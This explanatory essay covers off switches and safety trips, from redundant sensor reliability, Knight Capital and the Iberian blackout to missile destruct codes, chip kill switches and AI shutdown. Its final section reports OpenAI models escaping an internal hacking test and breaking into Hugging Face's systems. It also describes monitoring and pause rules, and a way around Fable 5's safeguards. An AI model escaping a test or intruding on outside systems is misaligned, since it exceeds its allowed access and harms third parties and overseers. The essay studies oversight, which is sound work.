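That is one miss in about 39,000. Squaring 0.0044 gives 0.000019, which is too low because both channels are least reliable at the same time, late in the year.

The assumption of independence is usually too generous. Both sensors may come from the same bad batch, the same technician may set both of them wrongly, or one flood may ruin both. Engineers allow for this by assuming that a share β of the failures disables both channels together. With β at 5 per cent:

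two channels with common causes: ((1 − β)λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + βλ*T* ÷ 2 = 0.00024

Common causes now account for nine-tenths of the total. The second channel makes the trip about 18 times as reliable, compared with 170 times if the channels were independent. A third identical channel would add very little. Using a different kind of sensor from another manufacturer, which reduces β, or testing more often would help more. A single channel tested monthly has a failure probability of about 0.00037, not far from that of two channels tested yearly.

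Extra channels also cause extra false stops. If each channel trips for no reason at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, one channel causes about 8,760 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.09 false stops a year, or one in about 11 years. Two channels, either of which can shut off the burner, cause twice as many, about 0.18 a year. The designer could require both channels to agree, but then the failure of either one would disable the trip, and the probability of a missed stop would be 0.0088, double that of a single channel.

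A common compromise is to install three channels and stop the machine when any two of them call for it. One faulty channel can then neither stop the boiler nor prevent it from stopping. For a false stop, one of the three must trip wrongly, and one of the other two must do the same before a technician has repaired the first. If the repair takes *R* = 24 hours:

two out of three: 3*s* × 2*s* × *R* × 8,760 = 0.0001 false stops a year

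| Arrangement | Missed stops per demand, independent failures | Missed stops per demand, 5% common cause | False stops a year, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.09 |
| Two channels, either trips | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 0.18 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 0.0001 |

These formulas are approximations that hold when λ*T* is much smaller than 1. They assume that the channels are identical and fail at a constant rate, that the yearly test finds every hidden fault, that the test and any repair after it take no time, and that a false trip in one channel is noticed immediately. The figure of 0.0001, one false stop in about 8,000 years, is the least trustworthy. If 5 per cent of false trips also had a common cause, such as a dip in the power supply, the rate would be about 0.0045 a year, some 35 times higher. The third channel would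 still be worthwhile, since a single channel causes about 20 times as many false stops as this higher rate.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that no automatic limit stopped. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

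The error was in a router, a program that took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already bought or sold, and didn't test Power Peg afterwards. Without the count, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

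In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting switched Power Peg on. In response to 212 customer orders, Power Peg sent millions of orders to the exchanges, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and in other stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought.

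Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

The account where the unwanted shares piled up also had a $2 million limit that might have worked as a trip, but nothing connected it to the router. At the average pace of that morning, the positions grew by more than $2 million every second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, which gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

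A tight limit on that account might have caused false stops, because the account also held positions from other sources. The SEC mentions a better measurement, comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 50,000, something is wrong whatever the market is doing. A watchdog would not have helped, because the faulty server was working at full speed.

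Knight had no automatic trip, so its staff had to stop the trading themselves, and they had no procedure for doing so. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses from growing, although Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

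Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Most firms had to comply from July 2011. The rule still applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer. They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. A monitoring screen that shows trades afterwards does not satisfy the rule.

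Brokers must also keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulatory body, says that this certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls. Knight's chief executive had signed one in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The review supporting that certificate had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

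### The Iberian blackout

Knight needed an automatic trip and didn't have one, but trips can also contribute to a failure. The electricity grid of Spain and Portugal had thousands of them, and they helped cause the blackout of 28 April 2025, in which more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators carried out the main investigation. It presented its conclusions in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

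When a household fuse blows, the excess current stops. Power plants also disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, because it can damage their equipment, but in Spain that day each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants that remained.

Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains how the disconnection of one power plant could trip the next. An alternating-current grid contains reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and may produce it when lightly loaded. Spain's wind and solar plants generally absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its electricity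 became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which could trip another plant.

The trouble began with two periods of swings in power and voltage across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a timeline based on the panel's report. From 12:32 p.m. large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and smaller ones by 208. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, which disconnected another 355 megawatts. Plants near Badajoz disconnected 727 megawatts at 12:33:16, and plants in several regions disconnected another 928 in the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe's grid, and five seconds later they had lost their last link to France.

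Many of these trips came too early. Spain's rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and plants were supposed to stay connected up to Spain's limit. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants had lower limits, and that some disconnected instantly, without a delay to let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings left little room, because some plants were allowed to disconnect at 435 kilovolts, a voltage the grid was still permitted to reach.

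Each of these trips may have protected the plant that tripped, but for the grid as a whole the early ones were false stops, and they were not independent. In the reliability calculation for the boiler, common causes account for a small share of all failures, but here the same rising voltage reached hundreds of installations, many with similar settings. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had the same weakness when one power cut led them all to request help at once.

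Relays are another automatic defence. When a grid loses too much generation, its frequency falls, and they disconnect some customers to restore the balance. In Spain and Portugal, the relays worked as required but still failed, because they responded to low frequency and the main problem was high voltage. Bialek points out that disconnecting customers also tended to raise the voltage further, because their equipment absorbs reactive power.

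The ENTSO-E panel found no single root cause of the blackout, so the trips are only part of the explanation. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to manually connect the large coils that lower the voltage, and only about 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32. With better control, the voltage might never have reached the plants' limits. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reported that missing data prevented the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections, and that several plant owners had no fault records.

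Raising the trip limits alone would expose equipment to more dangerous voltages, so the panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, cover the grid as well as the plants. The panel says grid operators should check that plants' protection settings match what the system needs, and investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation, before a faulty setting can contribute to a blackout. It says small solar installations should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. It also wants the coils to be controlled automatically and Spain's grid to operate between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would leave a gap between normal voltages and those at which plants disconnect.

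Spain has begun introducing voltage control that would slow a cascade at its source. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) reports that a revised procedure, approved by the regulator in June 2025, lets the grid operator use renewable plants to control the voltage and provides payment for the more demanding form of the service. By October 2025 the operator had run authorisation tests on the first such plants. A plant that adjusts its reactive power as the voltage rises helps keep its neighbours connected, but that help ends if the plant itself trips.

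## Why designers leave off switches out

Designers who leave out an off switch often worry that it will stop the system when it should keep running. Something similar happened in Spain, where devices meant to protect individual power plants helped to black out the whole grid. Other designers leave the switch out because they trust the rest of the machine, or because every stop costs money.

### Hostile use

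A missile on a test flight usually carries explosives that an officer on the ground can set off by radio if it veers off course, but nuclear missiles on duty in the United States do not. Allen and Levin (2024) write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate these missiles after launch, and that this was a deliberate choice.

Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, whom Allen and Levin quote, it feared that the Soviets might set them all off in midflight. One of its early commanders, General Thomas Power, warned that any recall mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. An arsenal that the enemy could switch off by radio would not be a deterrent. The *Enterprise* would have the same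 problem if one command could shut down its engines, because Moriarty might give that command.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) set out to answer this objection. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of their weapons launched by accident or without authority. Frankel searched the archives of the US Air Force and defence contractors, and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this.

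In the proposed system, sensors at the silos and satellites that see the heat of a rocket's exhaust would report every launch to a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send a destruct code to the missile by satellite. The code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros, stored in advance in both the missile and the centre. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such strings. If the missile accepts 100 attempts, the chance that an enemy guesses the right one is:

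100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 = 0.000000023

An enemy who gets 100 attempts at guessing a missile's destruct code has about a one in 43 million chance of succeeding. An enemy would probably attack many missiles at once, but even with 100 attempts at each of 1,000 missiles, all with different codes, the chance of destroying at least one is about one in 43,000. Attempts must be limited because a computer could broadcast all 4.3 billion possible strings within seconds. The receiver must therefore listen only briefly and accept just enough attempts to allow for transmission errors.

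Because a spy could steal the code instead of guessing it, Frankel would change the codes regularly, with the missile generating each new one and sending it to the centre encrypted. For example, if the new code is 011010 and both ends hold the secret key 110110, the missile compares the two digit by digit and writes 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The centre repeats the comparison with 010011 and the key to recover 011010. Someone who intercepts 010011 learns nothing about the new code, because any six-digit code could have produced it with a suitable key. This holds only if each key is random and used once.

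The centres could also split each code between them, so that a spy in one centre would have only a piece of it. If a code needed any two of three pieces, for example, one traitor could not destroy a missile alone, and the other two centres could still destroy it if one centre were lost. The boiler's two-out-of-three trip works on the same principle.

None of this eliminates the risk of espionage, and Frankel quotes the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy's view that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. The last part of the design is meant to provide that assurance. Once the control centre has confirmed that a launch was intended, it can send a disable code, which makes the missile ignore the destruct code for the rest of its flight. Nobody can reverse this remotely. If the decision to attack is already irrevocable, the centre can send the disable code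 before the launch order.

The disable code addresses Strategic Air Command's fear as long as it arrives before an enemy can use stolen destruct codes. But a rogue officer who stole the disable code could launch a missile that nobody could stop. Frankel suggests keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command even when commanders lower down have authority to launch.

Retired submarine commanders had a different objection. They were "extremely uncomfortable" with a destruct system, mainly because it would make the weapon more complex and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more. These electronic locks, which the navy's missiles did not have in 1990, prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code, whereas a destruct system would leave the captain free to fire.

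A fault in the added circuit could destroy a missile even if no enemy guessed the code, so the long odds against guessing do not resolve the commanders' objection. If, hypothetically, such faults destroyed one missile in 10,000, a missile would be more than 4,000 times as likely to be lost to a fault as to an enemy's guess. Frankel calculates that the satellite transmitter would need no more than 12 watts and concludes that the electronics are conventional, but conventional electronics can still fail inside a warhead.

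The value of the switch also depends on how likely a mistaken launch is. *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (Costlow, 2024) lists existing safeguards on land-based missiles, including manual locks, safing pins and orders from other launch centres that inhibit a launch. The Air Force also requires its nuclear software to make preventing a launch far easier than enabling one. All of these safeguards work before the missile leaves the silo, so they make an unauthorised launch less likely but cannot stop a missile in flight.

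A destruct system might also change how leaders behave. Some plans call for launching missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's weapons land. If leaders could destroy their missiles in flight, they would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. Being able to abort could prevent a war started by mistake, but it could also tempt a president to launch as a bluff. Frankel thought the history of the previous 40 years made the bluff unlikely.

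Allen and Levin argue that modern encryption makes a secure one-way abort link possible, and want it included in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III missile. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach Russia and could receive a signal for nearly all of that time, until hot ionised gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio. They assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, so their argument doesn't address part of Power's warning, which was about insiders.

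### Trust and ownership

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, also fears that an enemy would use an off switch. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, rejects proposals for built-in controls that could disable its chips remotely without the user's consent. The company calls such controls a gift to hackers and points out that its chips are inside CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

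Nvidia also objects that the chip belongs to the customer. It compares a built-in kill switch to a dealer keeping a remote control for a car's parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. It doesn't object to the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. It argues that a switch controlled by someone else would make customers distrust American technology. AI companies have raised some of the same objections to laws that would require them to be able to shut down their models.

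The statement cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled phone calls, but the government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen in with legal authority. Buyers distrusted it, and researchers found flaws. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published the best known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. This supports Nvidia's claim that built-in controls can be badly designed, although that flaw mainly hurt the government. An equivalent flaw in an off switch would keep it from stopping the system when it should.

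Supporters of hardware controls start from the problem of chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them legally in other countries and send them on. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe several possible controls, including a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence. They argue that researchers should develop such controls now because new hardware takes years to reach the market, and governments can decide later whether to use the controls.

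*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most detailed design. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary task, such as routing data, and keeps a count of how many more operations it may perform. The count is zero when the chip is switched on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer, who signs it with a secret key. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its count, then subtracts one for every operation. When the count reaches zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip's results become useless.

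The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, so the complaint that a kill switch is a single weak point does not apply, at least inside the chip.

With Frankel's switch, a missile keeps flying until it receives a valid destruct code, whereas Petrie's stops a chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie's works this way because no "off" signal can reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. But this makes the licence issuer's key the weak point outside the chip. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable every chip, and one who cut the connection would stop the chips when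 their licences ran out.

Petrie discusses both dangers. The issuer would keep backups of the key in several places, and licences would last for days to give staff time to restore a broken connection. Several independent parties would have to cooperate to use the key, as with Frankel's split codes, and different batches of chips would have different keys. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet tested them on a large fleet of working chips.

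Slowing a chip when its licence expires, instead of shutting it off, would also reduce the damage from a false stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would hinder the training of a large AI model, but the chip might still manage a small job.

Technical precautions do little to settle who should control an off switch. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states would not accept a switch that gave another government power over their computers. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch might help, but this proposal has only been outlined so far. Ansari also says built-in off switches still need research, and cites an estimate that such on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop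 and another four years to spread widely.

US legislation has moved towards locating chips and away from disabling them. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the Senate, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to an off switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch.

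A server at a known place can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message, which includes proof of the chip's identity. A radio or light signal can travel at most 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location-check software could not slow or stop the chip, so the comparison with the Clipper chip fails. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that even location checks could give attackers a new way in.

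The Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, is close to becoming law. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

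Nvidia has moved in the same direction. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to run its monitoring software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It can help locate a smuggled chip, but someone still has to recover it in person.

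### Cost and confidence in software

A designer who trusts the software may see a separate protective circuit as a waste of money, because the circuit can break, software does not wear out, and the computer that already controls the machine can also check for danger. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) reasoned this way about the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that at least three of them died from their injuries.

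The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used a beam about 100 times as strong, aimed at a metal target to produce the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, the patient received the beam directly.

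An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which came from older machines. In a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. It missed this one, and the machine prepared the strong beam while the turntable was set for electrons.

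The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant little to the operator, and suggested that the dose had been too low. The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later estimates put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with a prescribed 180. An emergency stop would have helped little, because the overdose took less than a second. The intercom and video monitor were not working that day, so the operator could not tell that the patient was hurt.

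A physicist at the University of Chicago found that the software of the older Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25's. New students learning to use the machine often made corrections in odd sequences, and it would blow fuses and trip breakers. Its protective circuits were preventing the overdose, but nobody knew why the machine kept stopping until news of the Therac-25 accidents spread.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. Software does not wear out, but a design error is present in every copy from the first day, and testing finds it only if somebody happens to try the right sequence of keys. A second program that uses the same code may have the same error, just as two pressure sensors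 from one bad batch may fail together. A simple electrical interlock is useful because it is likely to fail for different reasons.

Leveson and Turner concluded that software should not have sole responsibility for safety. AECL's 1987 changes to the Therac-25 included a separate hardware circuit to shut off the beam. The machine also stopped too often for minor reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days it showed about 40 dose-rate faults, nearly all harmless to the patient. People who see that many false alarms get used to pressing "proceed".

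### Lost output

Many factory machines have an interlocked guard, a door or cover with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens it. To a production manager, each opening is lost time. If a fitter has to open the guard 40 times in an eight-hour shift to adjust a tool, and each restart takes 30 seconds, restarting takes up 20 minutes, or about 4 per cent of the shift. The guard may also hide the part of the machine that the fitter needs to watch. Taping a spare magnet to the door switch takes a few seconds and solves both problems, because the machine can then run with the guard open.

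The German accident insurers' association, then called HVBG, studied how often workers bypass protective devices on machines and published the results in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006). It collected several hundred questionnaires, mainly from safety specialists who knew the metalworking industry. The respondents estimated that workers bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time, and that bypassing played a part in about a quarter of the accidents on such machines.

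The respondents gave estimates and did not inspect a random sample of machines, so 37 per cent could be some way off. The figure also covers only one industry in one country two decades ago. It counts guards disabled permanently together with guards disabled for an afternoon, so it is hard to tell how often workers were unprotected. But even if the true share was half as large, about one device in five was not reliably protecting workers.

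HVBG's researchers concentrated on why people bypass guards rather than on stricter discipline. They developed a checklist for judging whether each task on a machine, such as setting up, cleaning or clearing a jam, would be faster, easier or more precise without the guard. If so, the designer should expect someone to bypass the guard. The international standard on guard interlocks, ISO 14119, now includes a similar method.

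The usual remedy is to let people do the task safely with the guard open. A machine can have a set-up mode in which it moves slowly and only while the fitter holds a three-position grip switch. A window in the guard can let the fitter see the tool. Door switches that respond only to their own coded magnet are harder to bypass, because a spare magnet no longer works, but people still have a reason to find another method if the guard gets in their way.

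### When a switch is worth fitting

All these disputes involve weighing the harm that a switch prevents against the harm and expense it causes. A simple rule is to fit the switch if

expected harm averted > false stops + hostile use + upkeep

with every term in pounds a year. Suppose a company runs a large fleet of delivery robots and is considering a remote off switch. There is a 3 per cent chance each year of a dangerous fault that would cause £20 million of harm, and the switch would prevent it three times out of four. The expected harm averted is 0.03 × £20 million × 0.75 = £450,000 a year. False stops would cost £40,000 and upkeep £30,000. An attacker who took over the switch could disable the whole fleet, at a cost of £500 million. All these figures are invented.

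| Pounds a year | 0.5% yearly chance of an attack | 0.05% yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| False stops | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Upkeep | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Hostile use | 2,500,000 | 250,000 |
| Net benefit | −2,120,000 | 130,000 |

The switch is worth including only if the annual chance of an attack is below 0.076 per cent (£380,000 ÷ £500 million), or about one attack in 1,300 years, so it is worthwhile at 0.05 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent. No company can measure a probability that small from its own experience, so the decision depends on judgement about how well the switch is protected.

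The company can also limit the damage from one attack. If it divides the robots into ten groups with separate keys, and a thief can steal only one key, the loss falls to £50 million. Even with a 0.5 per cent annual chance of theft, the expected cost of hostile use is then £250,000 a year, and the switch is worth fitting. This works only if having ten keys does not make a theft more likely. If each key had its own 0.5 per cent chance of being stolen, the expected cost would be £2.5 million again, although the losses would come in smaller amounts.

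The result can also reverse if staff bypass the switch. If they find it a nuisance and disconnect it often enough that it misses a third of the faults it would have stopped, the harm averted falls to £300,000. Even with a third fewer false stops, the remaining costs in the 0.05 per cent case are about £307,000, so the switch no longer pays for itself. Improving the switch so that staff leave it connected may be worth more than protecting it further against attack.

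An overconfidently low estimate of the danger can be enough to make a designer leave the switch out. Replacing the 3 per cent with a figure like AECL's 10⁻¹¹ would reduce the switch's estimated value to a small fraction of a penny a year. In the missile dispute, neither side has a reliable figure for the chance of an unauthorised launch or of a stolen code, and either event could be catastrophic. The two sides can use the rule to identify which figures they need to argue about, but not to work out what those figures are.

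The answer also depends on whose costs count. If only £150,000 of the £450,000 would fall on the company and the rest on passers-by, the switch would lose the company money even with the lower chance of attack. It would still be a net benefit once passers-by are counted, so a regulator would have a reason to require it.

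## Off switches for AI systems

A regulator that wants to require an off switch for an AI model has to decide what the switch should turn off. A language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, and a company that sells access to a popular model loads copies of the file onto chips in many data centres. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models on its own platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Software sends each customer's request to a copy with spare capacity. Cutting the power to one data centre would send requests to copies elsewhere and stop unrelated work in the building.

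AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, are spread out even further. The model may run in one company's data centre, while the program that carries out its instructions runs on a customer's laptop and the database the agent is editing is on a third company's server. Stopping the model prevents new decisions, but a program the agent has already launched may keep running.

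### Where someone can stop a model

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible stops into levels. Each level has an "intervention owner", who can carry out the shutdown and may not be the model's developer. Most levels offer both narrow and broad stops. On a network, for instance, the owner could block one address or cut the links between many. The table shows five levels, with typical owners and side effects.

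| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who usually holds the control | What else the broad stop halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole group of chips | The data centre's operator | Other jobs on those chips |
| Data centre | Cut power to one rack | Cut power to the building | The data centre's operator | Every other customer's work there |
| Network | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses | Internet and cloud companies | Other services that use those links |
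| Model access | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Every product built on the model |
| Agent credentials | Cancel one agent's passwords and keys | Cancel those of all a company's agents | The company that uses the agents | The company's other automated work |

Some businesses can already buy a switch for the last of these levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true of credentials the product manages, because an agent could still use a password it had obtained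 elsewhere.

The right level at which to stop an AI system depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can suspend the account or block the address, and other customers may not notice. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without the operator's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several owners may have to coordinate broader stops. Before anyone gives an order, someone has to work out where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, and how to reach the person who controls that stop. People may have to answer these questions during the incident, whereas the designer of an emergency stop button answers them in advance by fixing its span of control.

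A model that people can download is harder to stop than one they use over the internet. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal guide for businesses, says that a switch for software on a customer's own equipment needs remote access to that equipment and works only if the customer hasn't disabled it. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them. Chips that need fresh licences to keep running, like those Petrie proposed, could still stop a downloaded model, but only if it runs on them.

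### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Somebody also has to decide when to use the switch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the procedure the company now follows when its monitoring raises an alarm.

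Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

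Under this rule, staff need proof to let the activity continue, but not to stop it. Knight Capital's staff did the opposite in 2012 by letting their router keep trading while they looked for the fault. The rule will cause some false stops, but the only loss from pausing a training run or a test is usually time and money.

Half an hour is a long time for a fast program, though. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. Knight's unwanted trades built up in less time. The pause also depends on people, since OpenAI describes it as something the teams do, not as an automatic step that happens even if nobody responds to the alert.

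The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's more capable models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks.

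*Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes a narrower stop for customers, a system that can automatically end a single conversation when it finds a possible problem. It reviews the agent's actions without delaying them, so an agent may finish a harmful action before the system ends the conversation. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

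### The June 2026 cut-off

A government can also order a shutdown, as the United States did on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter ordering the company to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier.

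Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models kept running.

The government used export law. Harvard Law Review describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, by which the government tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a notice applies immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The House of Representatives had passed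 a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result, code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are more specific than anything the government gave it. The company says it received only verbal evidence at first.

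The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) called emergency export controls a blunt tool and complained that the government had no proportionate remedy.

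The cut-off is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model worldwide within hours, at least when it cooperates and its customers have no copies of the weights. It also shows that cutting off only some users takes preparation. Anthropic could have blocked an individual account, but not a group of people it had no way to identify.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a legal process for ordering such shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

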